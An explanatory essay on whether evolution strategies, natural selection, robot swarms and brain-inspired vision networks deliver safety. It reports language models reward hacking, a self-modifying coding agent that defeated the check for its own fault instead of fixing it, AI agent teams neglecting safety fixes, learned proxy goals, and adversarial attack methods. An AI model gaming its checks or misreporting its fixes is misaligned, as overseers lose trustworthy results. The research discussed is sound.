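Researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they don't show how often evolution exploits faults in the score, or whether it does so more than other methods. Many of the faults were also easy to fix once noticed. Sims, for example, fixed one by letting his creatures fall over before he started measuring their speed. But he could see them fall, and a fault in the score for something like helpfulness may be much harder to see. The claim that selection breeds well-behaved agents held up only in its original setting of small worlds where the score rewarded the right behaviour.

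### Evolving a language model

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, are a branch of evolutionary search for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. A neural network's behaviour depends on such a list, its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that the method could not handle the billions of weights in a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that it can, using only 30 copies of the model per round.

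In each round, the computer makes N copies of the model and adds small random noise to every weight of every copy. Each copy answers the same questions and receives a reward. The computer then moves the original model towards the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse:

θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) × Σₙ Zₙεₙ

Here θ is the list of weights, εₙ is the random noise for copy n, and α sets how much the weights change. Copy n is tested with weights θ_old + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise. Zₙ is the copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it is negative for a copy that did worse than average.

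For example, a model might have a single weight of 2, with σ at 0.1 and α at 0.05. Four copies are given the noise values 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, so their weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.05 and 1.95. If they receive rewards of 8, 2, 6 and 4, their Z values are about 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. Multiplying each Z value by its copy's noise value and averaging the results gives about 0.78, and the weight rises by 0.05 times that, to about 2.04. The procedure retains little of Tierra's biology, because it has only one parent and discards all four copies after the update.

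The usual alternative is reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a popular version of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. GRPO randomizes the choice of words, whereas evolution strategies randomize the weights. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. They measure drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge.

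For their reward-hacking test, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give brief answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They trained the model on just two questions, what 3 + 5 is and whether penguins can fly if all birds can, and tested it on eight others. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 rounds, and both methods produced 30 answers per question in each round. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, each followed by the spread across runs.

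| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none observed |
| GRPO | penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none observed |
| Evolution | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none observed |
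| Evolution | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none observed |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution, which used no penalty, never did this. Its results also varied much less from run to run.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The main reason for doubt is in the table, which shows that a penalty of 0.0167 was enough to stop the nonsense and that GRPO then earned about as much reward as the best evolved models. Qiu and colleagues did not neglect the tuning, since they tried eleven penalty settings and, in further experiments, four learning rates. But they found only that evolution is convenient because it needs no penalty. They did not show that it avoids hacks better than well-tuned reinforcement learning. The drift figures favour evolution, but they are noisy and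 leave out the models that hacked.

The test was also unusual because cheating never scored higher than answering honestly. The shortest correct answer to 3 + 5 is one character long, so "8", "7" and "#" all earn full marks. A model that stays close to its original behaviour will answer "8", but one that drifts may give any answer, so the test measures drift more than whether a model resists an incentive to cheat. A harder test would let the model score higher by cheating than by working honestly, for example in a programming task where it could edit the checks on its own code.

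Qiu and colleagues explain their result by the way evolution averages reward over nearby weights. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 10, but only with weights so exact that one noisy copy of the model in a hundred gets it and the rest get nothing. The trick's average reward is 0.1. An honest strategy that earns 5 with any nearby weights averages 5, so evolution selects it. The researchers also argue that reinforcement learning, which makes a random choice at every word, has more chances to find a single symbol that earns a reward. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for the averaging explanation.

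Readers of *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, an online summary of the work, were sceptical. One pointed out that when the noise is small, evolution estimates the same direction of improvement as reinforcement learning. Another doubted that hacks are usually fragile, because always answering with one symbol is a very simple policy that might well survive any small change to the weights. This reader proposed testing the explanation directly by adding noise to a model that has learned to hack and measuring how quickly its reward falls. The summary mentions a couple of hacked answers from evolved models, whereas Qiu and colleagues report none.

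Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the brevity test. Other teams repeated the arithmetic comparison, in which a model must reach a target number from a given set of numbers, and their results cast doubt on the original baseline. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% accuracy for evolution and at most 14.8% for GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO and reported 53.0% for evolution and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of the paper's eight comparisons. A later version of the original paper added stronger reinforcement-learning baselines for arithmetic and mathematics, but not for the brevity test.

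In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) report more favourable results for evolution. On a newer model with 4 billion weights, evolution matched or beat GRPO on all four of their tasks when it ran for long enough. After training on arithmetic alone, the evolved model's answers to arithmetic questions had also drifted less than the GRPO model's (0.21 against 0.38), which fits the original finding. But when the evolved model went on to train on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. After all four tasks, the evolved model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly. The evolved model did better at following instructions, however.

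This happens because most of the change evolution makes to the weights is noise. If changing a weight makes no difference to the reward, the pushes on it from the 30 copies are random and mostly cancel, but not completely. Each round therefore moves the weight by a small random step with an average square of α²/N, where N is the number of copies. Over d such weights and T rounds, the squared distance from the starting point grows to about α²dT/N. With Hoy and colleagues' settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, 100 rounds per task and roughly 4 billion weights), the formula gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO's distances were 1.00 and 1.84.

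This random walk is harmless as long as the weights don't matter, but a weight that is irrelevant to arithmetic may matter for something else. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on a common-sense test fall by about 10% from its best level during arithmetic training with evolution, and it kept falling after arithmetic performance had stopped improving. With GRPO, accuracy on the common-sense test stayed level. A developer who fine-tunes a model after its safety training would want to know whether the effects of that training survive, and tests of general knowledge and common sense don't measure this.

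Evolution seems to preserve variety. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that evolved models are more likely than GRPO models to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, probably because GRPO concentrates on fewer ways of solving it. If evolution reduces reward hacking through smoothing, however, other methods can do the same. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reduced reward hacking by making ordinary reinforcement learning favour flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference. The claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking held up only in the original setting, one small task with two training questions.

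Evolutionary search in general offers no such protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and archives them as parents for later ones. Its creators scored it on fixing one of its own faults, and reported that some versions got a good score by defeating the check for the fault without fixing it.

### Did natural selection align brains with genes?

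Natural selection is by far the longest run of evolutionary search, and people who study AI alignment disagree about whether it is an encouraging example. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that natural selection has already solved a problem much like AI alignment. Genes are slow and stupid compared with the brains they build, as people may one day be compared with their AI systems. Because genes cannot steer an animal from moment to moment, they can only shape the circuits that determine what it finds rewarding and leave the rest to learning. A fish that found it rewarding to swim towards predators would get better at approaching them and be eaten.

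Miller illustrates this with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each creature in it inherited two neural networks. One stayed fixed for life and judged how well things were going. The other chose the creature's actions and learned from those judgements. The world contained food, obstacles and carnivores, but no rewards. The first creatures judged badly and so learned to do harmful things. Selection took many generations to produce creatures that learned what was good for them.

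In Miller's view, selection succeeded by giving animals many narrow drives, such as hunger and fear, that often conflict, with no master goal that combines them. An animal that tried directly to maximise its descendants would do worse, because the signs of future reproductive success are unreliable and arrive late, and because the animal or its rivals could manipulate such a goal. Pihlakas makes a similar case for giving an AI many needs instead of one measure to maximise.

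*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced human brains that search for ways to reach their own goals. Those goals are proxies that used to coincide with spreading genes. Selection acts on behaviour, so it did not favour a brain that wanted descendants over one that wanted sex when sex led to descendants anyway. Contraception later let people have sex without having children, and they went on wanting sex. Hubinger and colleagues worry that AI training will go wrong in the same way, because it also selects for behaviour, and a proxy is often simpler to represent and quicker to compute than the real goal.

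Both sides accept that brains don't aim at reproductive success, but they disagree about whether a brain has to aim at it to count as aligned. One standard is how animals behave in the conditions that shaped them, and animals do well by it. A stricter standard is whether they still serve the original goal after conditions change. Humans do less well by this one, since most now live in countries where the birth rate is too low to replace the population, although a population of eight billion is hardly a failure for human genes. The stricter standard is more relevant to AI, because developers will use AI in conditions they did not train it for.

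Miller is less optimistic about AI than this argument might suggest. By his account, almost every vertebrate species dies out within a million years, and the animals alive today are the survivors. Selection produced working reward circuits only after enormous numbers of others had failed, and he concludes that people should be very cautious about their own chances.

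## Robot swarms and the claim of built-in fault tolerance

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots with no central controller, in which each robot acts only on what it senses nearby and on signals from its neighbours. Engineers who built these swarms hoped they would keep working after losing some robots, as an ant colony does after losing some ants.

In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, written in the mid-2000s, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argued for using robot swarms in systems whose failure can kill people. A swarm has no chain of command, so no single breakdown can disable all of it, and because many identical robots work in parallel, the others can carry on when one fails. They wrote that fault tolerance therefore "comes for free", whereas designers of conventional distributed systems have to work hard for it. They had in mind robots that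 contain oil spills or search collapsed buildings, and also wondered about air traffic control, since large flocks of birds manage well without it. They suggested that a swarm might even tolerate members that work against the group.

### Going through the faults

The main evidence in *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) was a failure mode and effect analysis of a swarm of wireless robots that had to find a beacon and surround it. In this standard safety engineering method, the analyst lists every part that could fail, works out how each failure would affect each of the system's tasks, and marks the serious combinations. The list comes from inspection and brainstorming, so the method misses any fault that nobody thinks of.

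These robots did not know their own positions or each other's. Each one regularly broadcast its identity and a list of its neighbours. When a robot lost contact with a neighbour, it checked how many of its other neighbours were still in contact with the lost one. If there were no more than two or three, it was programmed to treat this as a sign that it was leaving the swarm and turn round. A robot that could see the beacon turned round after any lost connection, and this difference in behaviour drew the whole swarm towards the beacon.

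Most faults did little harm. A robot with a broken radio wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle. One with broken avoidance sensors may hit something, but its neighbours steer round it. A broken beacon sensor makes almost no difference, because the swarm's movement depends on many robots at once. Total power loss is the mildest fault for the swarm, even though it disables the robot completely. The robot stops transmitting, so the others drop it from the network and treat it as an obstacle.

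A robot is dangerous to the swarm when its motors fail but its radio still works. It cannot move but keeps broadcasting, so its neighbours still treat it as a member and turn back whenever they begin to lose touch with it, which in effect anchors the swarm. This is a partial failure, in which some of a unit's functions stop while the rest keep working. A software fault that leaves a robot stationary could have the same effect. Both faults are serious for the three behaviours that require the swarm to move or manoeuvre, and harmless or minor for the other two, staying together and maintaining a network. Of the 30 combinations of six faults and five behaviours, 6 were serious, 9 were minor and 15 had no effect.

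Winfield and Nembrini also made a rough calculation. They supposed that a single anchor stops the swarm, and that without one the swarm works as long as any robot does. Its reliability is then

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₂ᴺ

where N is the number of robots, p₁ is the chance that a robot loses only its motors, and p₂ is the chance that it fails completely. Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them are dead but more likely that one is an anchor. If p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.1, the best size is three or four robots, which is too few for the swarm to do its job. They attached a "health warning" to this result, and recommended that safety-critical swarms have some designed-in way of isolating partly failed robots. The same paper repeats that fault tolerance comes for free, which is hard to square with that advice.

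### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield then tested the claim physically in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Winfield had helped make the original claim, so he had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

The experiment used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots made for teaching, and replaced the radio with infrared light. Each robot flashes an infrared signal. If it has not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the flashes it can detect, which keeps the group together. A beacon shines infrared light on the group, and robots in its light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade. This difference moves the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. No single robot can tell where the beacon is, and the effect needs at least five robots.

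The experimenters disabled one or two robots, either completely or only in the motors, and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. They ran each condition ten times. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to get clear of a robot if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

| Condition | Mean time to break free (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 | 174 |
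| One complete failure | 387 | 132 |
| Two complete failures | 453 | 172 |
| One partial failure | 879 | 417 |
| Two partial failures | 1,279 | not given; the swarm arrived in only 6 of 10 runs |

One completely failed robot delayed the swarm by 59 seconds, a difference small enough relative to the variation between runs that it may be due to chance. A robot whose motors had failed delayed the swarm by more than nine minutes, because its infrared signal kept attracting the others. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four out of ten runs. Even in the six successful runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

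### Why a larger swarm may be less reliable

The obvious remedy is to add more robots. If one working robot were enough, and each failed independently with probability p, the whole swarm would fail with probability pᴺ, which soon becomes tiny as N grows. But this swarm needs at least five. Engineers describe such cases with a k-out-of-N model, in which a system of N parts works as long as at least k of them do. The chance that it is still working after time t is

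P = Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where r = e^(−t/M)

Here M is the average time before a robot fails, r is the chance that a given robot is still working at time t, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Each term is the chance that exactly i robots are working. Bjerknes and Winfield set M at eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 other robots. With N = 10 and k = 5, reliability starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes, when the swarm has travelled about 12 metres.

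This version treats a failed robot as merely absent. To include anchoring, Bjerknes and Winfield worked out how the time to break free, which they call the self-repair time, depends on the size of the swarm. Bjerknes had already found that larger swarms move more slowly, with a speed of

v = a/√N

probably because only robots near the front edge see the beacon, and they make up a smaller share of a larger group. If the robots keep the same spacing, the area of the swarm grows in proportion to N, so its diameter is

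d = b√N

where a and b are constants. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the others have to travel half the diameter to leave it behind. Dividing that distance by the speed gives

t = (b√N/2) ÷ (a/√N) = (b/2a) × N

When a swarm doubles in size, the distance it must travel grows by a factor of √2 and its speed falls by the same factor, so it takes twice as long to repair itself. The ten-robot swarm took 879 seconds with one partial failure, which makes the constant 87.9 seconds per robot.

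A larger swarm also has more robots that can fail during this longer time, so the expected number of failures during one repair grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, while the number it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. Since the ten robots always coped with one partial failure but often not with two, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can tolerate 10% of its members failing, and set k at 0.9N. Ten robots need about 15 minutes to break free. An average of 0.3 robots fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate one. Forty robots need almost an hour, in which an average of 4.6 fail, and the swarm can tolerate only four. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for ten robots, 0.89 for twenty and 0.5 for forty. With more reliable robots that lasted 24 hours on average, the swarm could grow to 70 before its reliability dropped to 0.9.

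These projections are much weaker evidence than the ten-robot trials. They concern one algorithm, which nobody ran with forty robots. The repair constant comes from a single swarm size, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 10% rule may not hold for larger groups. They also assumed the worst case, in which every failure leaves a robot immobile but still signalling. The exact figure of forty therefore deserves little weight, but the argument behind it is stronger because it depends only on repair time growing with the swarm.

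### What survives of the claim

Bjerknes and Winfield limit their conclusion to teamwork, where the result depends on robots interacting, and exclude parallel work that any robot could do alone. Simulations in James O'Keeffe's *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) support the distinction. The simulated robots collected resources and returned them to a base. In an open arena where each of ten robots knew its own position, a healthy robot typically collected 10 items in 15 minutes. A healthy robot still collected 9 to 11 when the motors of 20% to 60% of the swarm were failing.

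The result changed when the robots had to pass through corridors and could find their way only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base. In a swarm of ten, the typical haul of a healthy robot fell from 4 items to 1 or none. With twenty robots it hardly fell at all, so the larger swarm was safer in this task. Fault tolerance depends on how much the healthy robots rely on the faulty ones and whether there are enough spare robots to fill the gaps.

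Using more robots can also reduce reliability if each one has to be cheaper. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) simulated groups in which each robot's failure rate rose with group size, as it might if the builders had to make the robots smaller. A group of 1,000 consistently covered more ground than a single robot when the rate depended only weakly on group size, but the single robot overtook groups of every size when the rate rose more steeply. The single robot could not fail in these simulations, which biases the comparison in its favour.

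Winfield and colleagues claimed that a swarm, unlike a conventional system, tolerates faults without special effort from its designers. That claim failed because one or two partly broken robots could hold back or stop a swarm much like the one that had inspired the claim. A narrower claim holds, that robots working independently in open space can lose some of their number with little effect on the rest. These studies did not compare a swarm with a centrally controlled team facing the same faults, so they do not show which is safer.

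### Robots that watch one another

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, an active way of dealing with faulty members. Both worked with Timmis, Ismail and colleagues on an attempt to build one, described in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016). The design borrowed from the granuloma, a wall of immune cells that forms around infected ones. The team simulated robots whose batteries were too low to drive but not too low to signal. This fault is realistic, because real e-puck robots kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels stopped.

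In the simulation, three such robots out of ten brought the swarm to a halt. Under the new rule, a failing robot signals for help, and as many neighbours as it needs gather round to share their charge. The other robots treat this cluster as an obstacle and move on. With this rule, the swarm reached the beacon even with five failing robots, whereas with two simpler ways of sharing charge it could not do so with three. But the rule had not yet been run on physical robots, and it works only if a faulty robot can detect and signal its own fault.

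A detector that compares robots with one another avoids this problem. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes one modelled on antibodies. Each robot stores short recordings of behaviour, such as its speed, turning and power use over five seconds. A recording's score rises when the robot's recent behaviour matches it and falls when other robots' behaviour matches it too. A high score means the robot is doing something its neighbours are not, and the detector treats the robot as faulty once the score passes a threshold. The detector also keeps examples of known faults so that it recognises them sooner, and partly because comparison with neighbours is less useful when most of the swarm is wearing out at once. In simulations, it kept swarms with gradually wearing parts at 70% to 97% of their performance in perfect conditions.

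Switching off a faulty robot turns a partial failure into a complete one, which the early analysis had classed as the least serious kind. But in the 2025 simulations, switched-off robots blocked corridors. Even in the open they formed clusters, because a robot steering round a stopped one spends longer beside it and is more likely to fail there too. O'Keeffe compared this policy with predictive maintenance, in which a robot returns to base for repair while it still can. With the antibody detector, robots collected at least 64% more under predictive maintenance in ten of eleven comparisons.

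That margin overstates the advantage of predictive maintenance because the detector raised the alarm early, which suits a robot that is returning to base but wastes one that is about to be switched off. Compared with the switch-off policy under ideal detection and the best possible timing, predictive maintenance ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. The exception in both comparisons was a group of five robots, which was too small to navigate properly. Predictive maintenance also saves the robots, but it needs a base they can reach.

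Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) at the Université Libre de Bruxelles studied faults that come and go, such as a position signal that sometimes fails among obstacles. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, they agree that swarms tolerate complete failures much better than partial ones, and note that a single robot spreading false information can severely disrupt a swarm. This counts against the early hope that swarms would tolerate hostile members. In the researchers' system, the robots set up backup communication paths in advance, compare the information from each path, and switch to the backup when the two differ too much. The system worked in formations of 20 robots, though the researchers assumed that the leader was free of faults. The robots organise this hierarchy themselves and any of them can become the leader, but it still partly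 restores the chain of command that swarms were supposed to do without.

Field experiments in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) show that active checking can work outside simulation. The robots detected all 140 deliberate attempts to make them collide, an average of 3.2 seconds ahead, and avoided every collision. Unreliable and delayed communication was the main obstacle to larger swarms, although earlier simulations had suggested it would be computing power. Other recent tests still cover only the easier kind of fault. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), "partial robot failures" means that some robots drop out altogether, so the swarm's success in coping with them is little evidence about anchoring.

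Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, proposed ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. The first four cover ethics, law, whether anyone can reconstruct a failure afterwards, and whether users can intervene. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and security, each once for the individual robot and once for the swarm. Their example is a hypothetical swarm of 100 floating "bubblebots" that monitor pollution in a harbour. One bubblebot is too small to damage a boat, but a hundred gathering in one place might. A robot with a faulty sensor may only display the wrong colour, while a fault in how the robots combine their readings could let pollution go unnoticed. The checklist is a sensible aid to design, though Hunt and Hauert call it preliminary and tried it only on paper.

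Teams of AI agents offer a parallel, though not a test of the claim about insects. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that when Anthropic's Claude models built software to detect sepsis, they were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures in a team than alone, and less likely to fix the failures they found. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification brought the team's results back into the range of single agents.

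## Brain-inspired vision networks and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph of a chihuahua that a vision model labelled a microwave. People rarely seem to make such mistakes, so several groups have built image-recognition networks that imitate parts of the eye or the visual cortex, and reported that these networks were much harder to fool. In three of the best-known cases, the reported improvement shrank or collapsed when other researchers attacked the networks more carefully.

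### Small changes that add up

A program that recognises handwritten digits receives each picture as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the program's weights to lower a cost, which is high when the answer is wrong. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the cost. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to do this, the fast gradient sign method:

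x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓC)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and C is the cost. The gradient ∇ₓC contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. Each pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore gets brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the cost.

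The method works because many small changes add up. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each pixel by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If ε is 0.25 and every pixel's change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by 784 × 0.01 × 0.25, or about 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only 0.07.

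Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and trims the total change so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. The usual ε for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 increments between the darkest and brightest values in an ordinary image file.

Researchers report the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly. This figure is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed.

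The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on adversarial images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Brains presumably do not learn to see this way, so researchers hoped to find a less compute-intensive defence in biology.

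### Saturated networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) based their protection on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. A unit in an artificial network may add up hundreds of inputs, which lets small changes accumulate. In a dendrite, only about 10 to 100 inputs add up in this simple way. Beyond that, parts of the branch behave like switches that are firmly off or firmly on, and a small change in input does not flip them.

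Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They trained ordinary networks with an extra penalty that pushed the units towards switch-like behaviour. One of their networks used sigmoid units, which turn an input z into an output between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of this curve is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)). It is 0.25 when z is 0 and about 0.00005 when z is 10, where the output is nearly 1 and hardly changes. A unit in this flat region is saturated. The penalty was proportional to the sum of all the units' slopes, so training pushed the units into the flat regions.

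Nayebi and Ganguli tested convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. A saturated network got 98.45% of attacked digits right, compared with 83.83% for an adversarially trained one and 5.62% for a plain one. All three got about 99.3% of ordinary digits right. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks that took many steps, and in some cases even 30 million steps did not make a saturated network misread a 3 as a 7.

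In hindsight, the failure to reach a picture that the network would classify as a 7 in 30 million steps was a warning that the search was not working. The procedure did not limit how far the picture could change, so the search could have ended at any of the many real 7s that the network would classify correctly.

The following month, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explained this apparent resistance in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own saturated networks and looked at the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a plain network. For 97.9% of the pictures, every element was zero, so the fast gradient sign method left the picture unchanged. The test had counted correct answers on these unchanged pictures as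 resistance to attack.

The zeros came from rounding. For an input of 20, a sigmoid unit's output is about 0.999999998, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as exactly 1. The slope is then calculated as 1 × (1 − 1), or zero. If the input is scaled down to 10, the output is still almost 1, but the computer can calculate the slope. Brendel and Bethge calculated the gradients on a copy of the network scaled down in this way, then tested the original network on the altered pictures. The original's accuracy fell from 96.6% under the faulty test to 1.7%. A similar correction took a network with ReLU units, a common alternative to sigmoids, from 98.0% to 8.4%.

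This is gradient masking, which can happen wherever a model contains flat, jagged or random steps. Spiking networks are also prone to it. Nayebi and Ganguli had measured how flat their networks were and interpreted this flatness as protection. But flatness only keeps a gradient-based attack from finding which way to change the input, and a small change in the right direction may still alter the network's answer.

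Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they tested replications of the three-layer networks, not the convolutional network with the best score. They concluded only that the robustness had "yet to be shown" to be more than a numerical artefact. The claim failed for the kinds of network they tested, and the 98.45% result has no independent support.

### A model of the visual cortex

VOneNet, from 2020, copies the anatomy more closely. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes. Networks whose internal activity better predicted the recordings tended to be harder to fool (r = 0.85).

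They then replaced the first layers of several standard networks with a fixed model of V1. Each of its filters responds to stripes of a certain angle and width, based on measurements in monkeys. The filters feed two kinds of simulated cell. Simple cells respond only when a stripe is in the right position, and complex cells tolerate small shifts. The model then adds random noise that grows with the strength of each response, because real neurons respond a little differently to the same picture each time. The rest of the network trains as usual.

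On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, adding the V1 model to a standard network raised its accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1%. Adversarial training raised it to 52.3%, but cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.6% to 62.4%. The network with the V1 model scored 71.7% on ordinary photographs. On photographs with blur, fog and similar flaws, the network with the V1 model scored 40.0% and the adversarially trained network 32.3%.

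Having learned from earlier failures, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the attack, because random noise can mask gradients, and checked that accuracy fell to zero as the attack got stronger. But the attacks behind the headline figure were very weak. Under the per-pixel limit, the stronger attack could change each pixel by at most one brightness step (1/255), and the weaker one by a quarter of a step, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

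The 51.1% was an average over both strengths and three ways of measuring the size of a change, so it did not show how quickly the V1 model fell behind adversarial training as the changes got larger. *Bio-inspired Robustness* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2021), a review of seven such defences, gives separate figures for the per-pixel limit. At a quarter of a step, the V1 model was 1.1 percentage points ahead of adversarial training. At one step it was 25 points behind, and at four steps almost 34.

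Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the same V1 model at the standard limit of 8/255, using a small network and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. They also replaced the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed mathematical operation that uses no monkey data and breaks a picture into patterns of different sizes and angles. They added random noise of the same strength everywhere.

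| First stage of the network | Ordinary photographs (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with its own noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets with weak plain noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets with stronger plain noise | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

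AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, usually lowers accuracy more than PGD does. Here it lowered the noisy networks' accuracy less, which suggests that the noise interfered with it. Each attack gives only an upper limit on a network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, so the lower of the two figures is the better estimate. For the V1 model that is 9.5%, while giving the same answer for every image would score 10%. The wavelet network with weak noise scored about twice as high as the V1 model, with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but neither matched adversarial training.

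The wavelet network is a matched control for the monkey data. Robustness rose when those data were removed, whereas it should have fallen if it came from imitating a monkey's cortex. The match is imperfect because the two first stages produce outputs of different sizes, so Su and Kempe had to adjust the layers behind them, and they also tuned the strength of the plain noise. Wavelets are also mathematically similar to the V1 model's filters, so the experiment counts against the monkey measurements more than against the general idea of filtering a picture by size and angle. A cleaner comparison in the original paper leads to the same conclusion. Robustness hardly changed when Dapello and colleagues drew the filter settings evenly from the biological range, ignoring how common each setting is in monkeys.

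In the V1 model, replacing the neuron-like noise with plain noise reduced accuracy under PGD from 9.5% to almost nothing. This seems to favour biology, but the amount of noise may explain the difference as well as its kind. With the settings that Su and Kempe used, the neuron-like noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.76, while the strongest plain noise they tried in that model was 0.35.

The robustness claimed for VOneNet held up only in the original setting. VOneNet does resist very small changes to an image better than an undefended network, and it requires no extra training. However, it appeared to rival adversarial training only because the attacks used in the comparison were weak.

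### Copying the movements of the eye

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, were inspired by eye movements. The eye constantly makes tiny, involuntary jumps, so the brain never has to judge an object from one still image. Their network receives four copies of each picture at different resolutions, each with a random shift, some noise and small changes in contrast and colour. It also collects predictions from its intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves "dog" as the top prediction of earlier layers. A voting rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single overconfident layer can decide the outcome.

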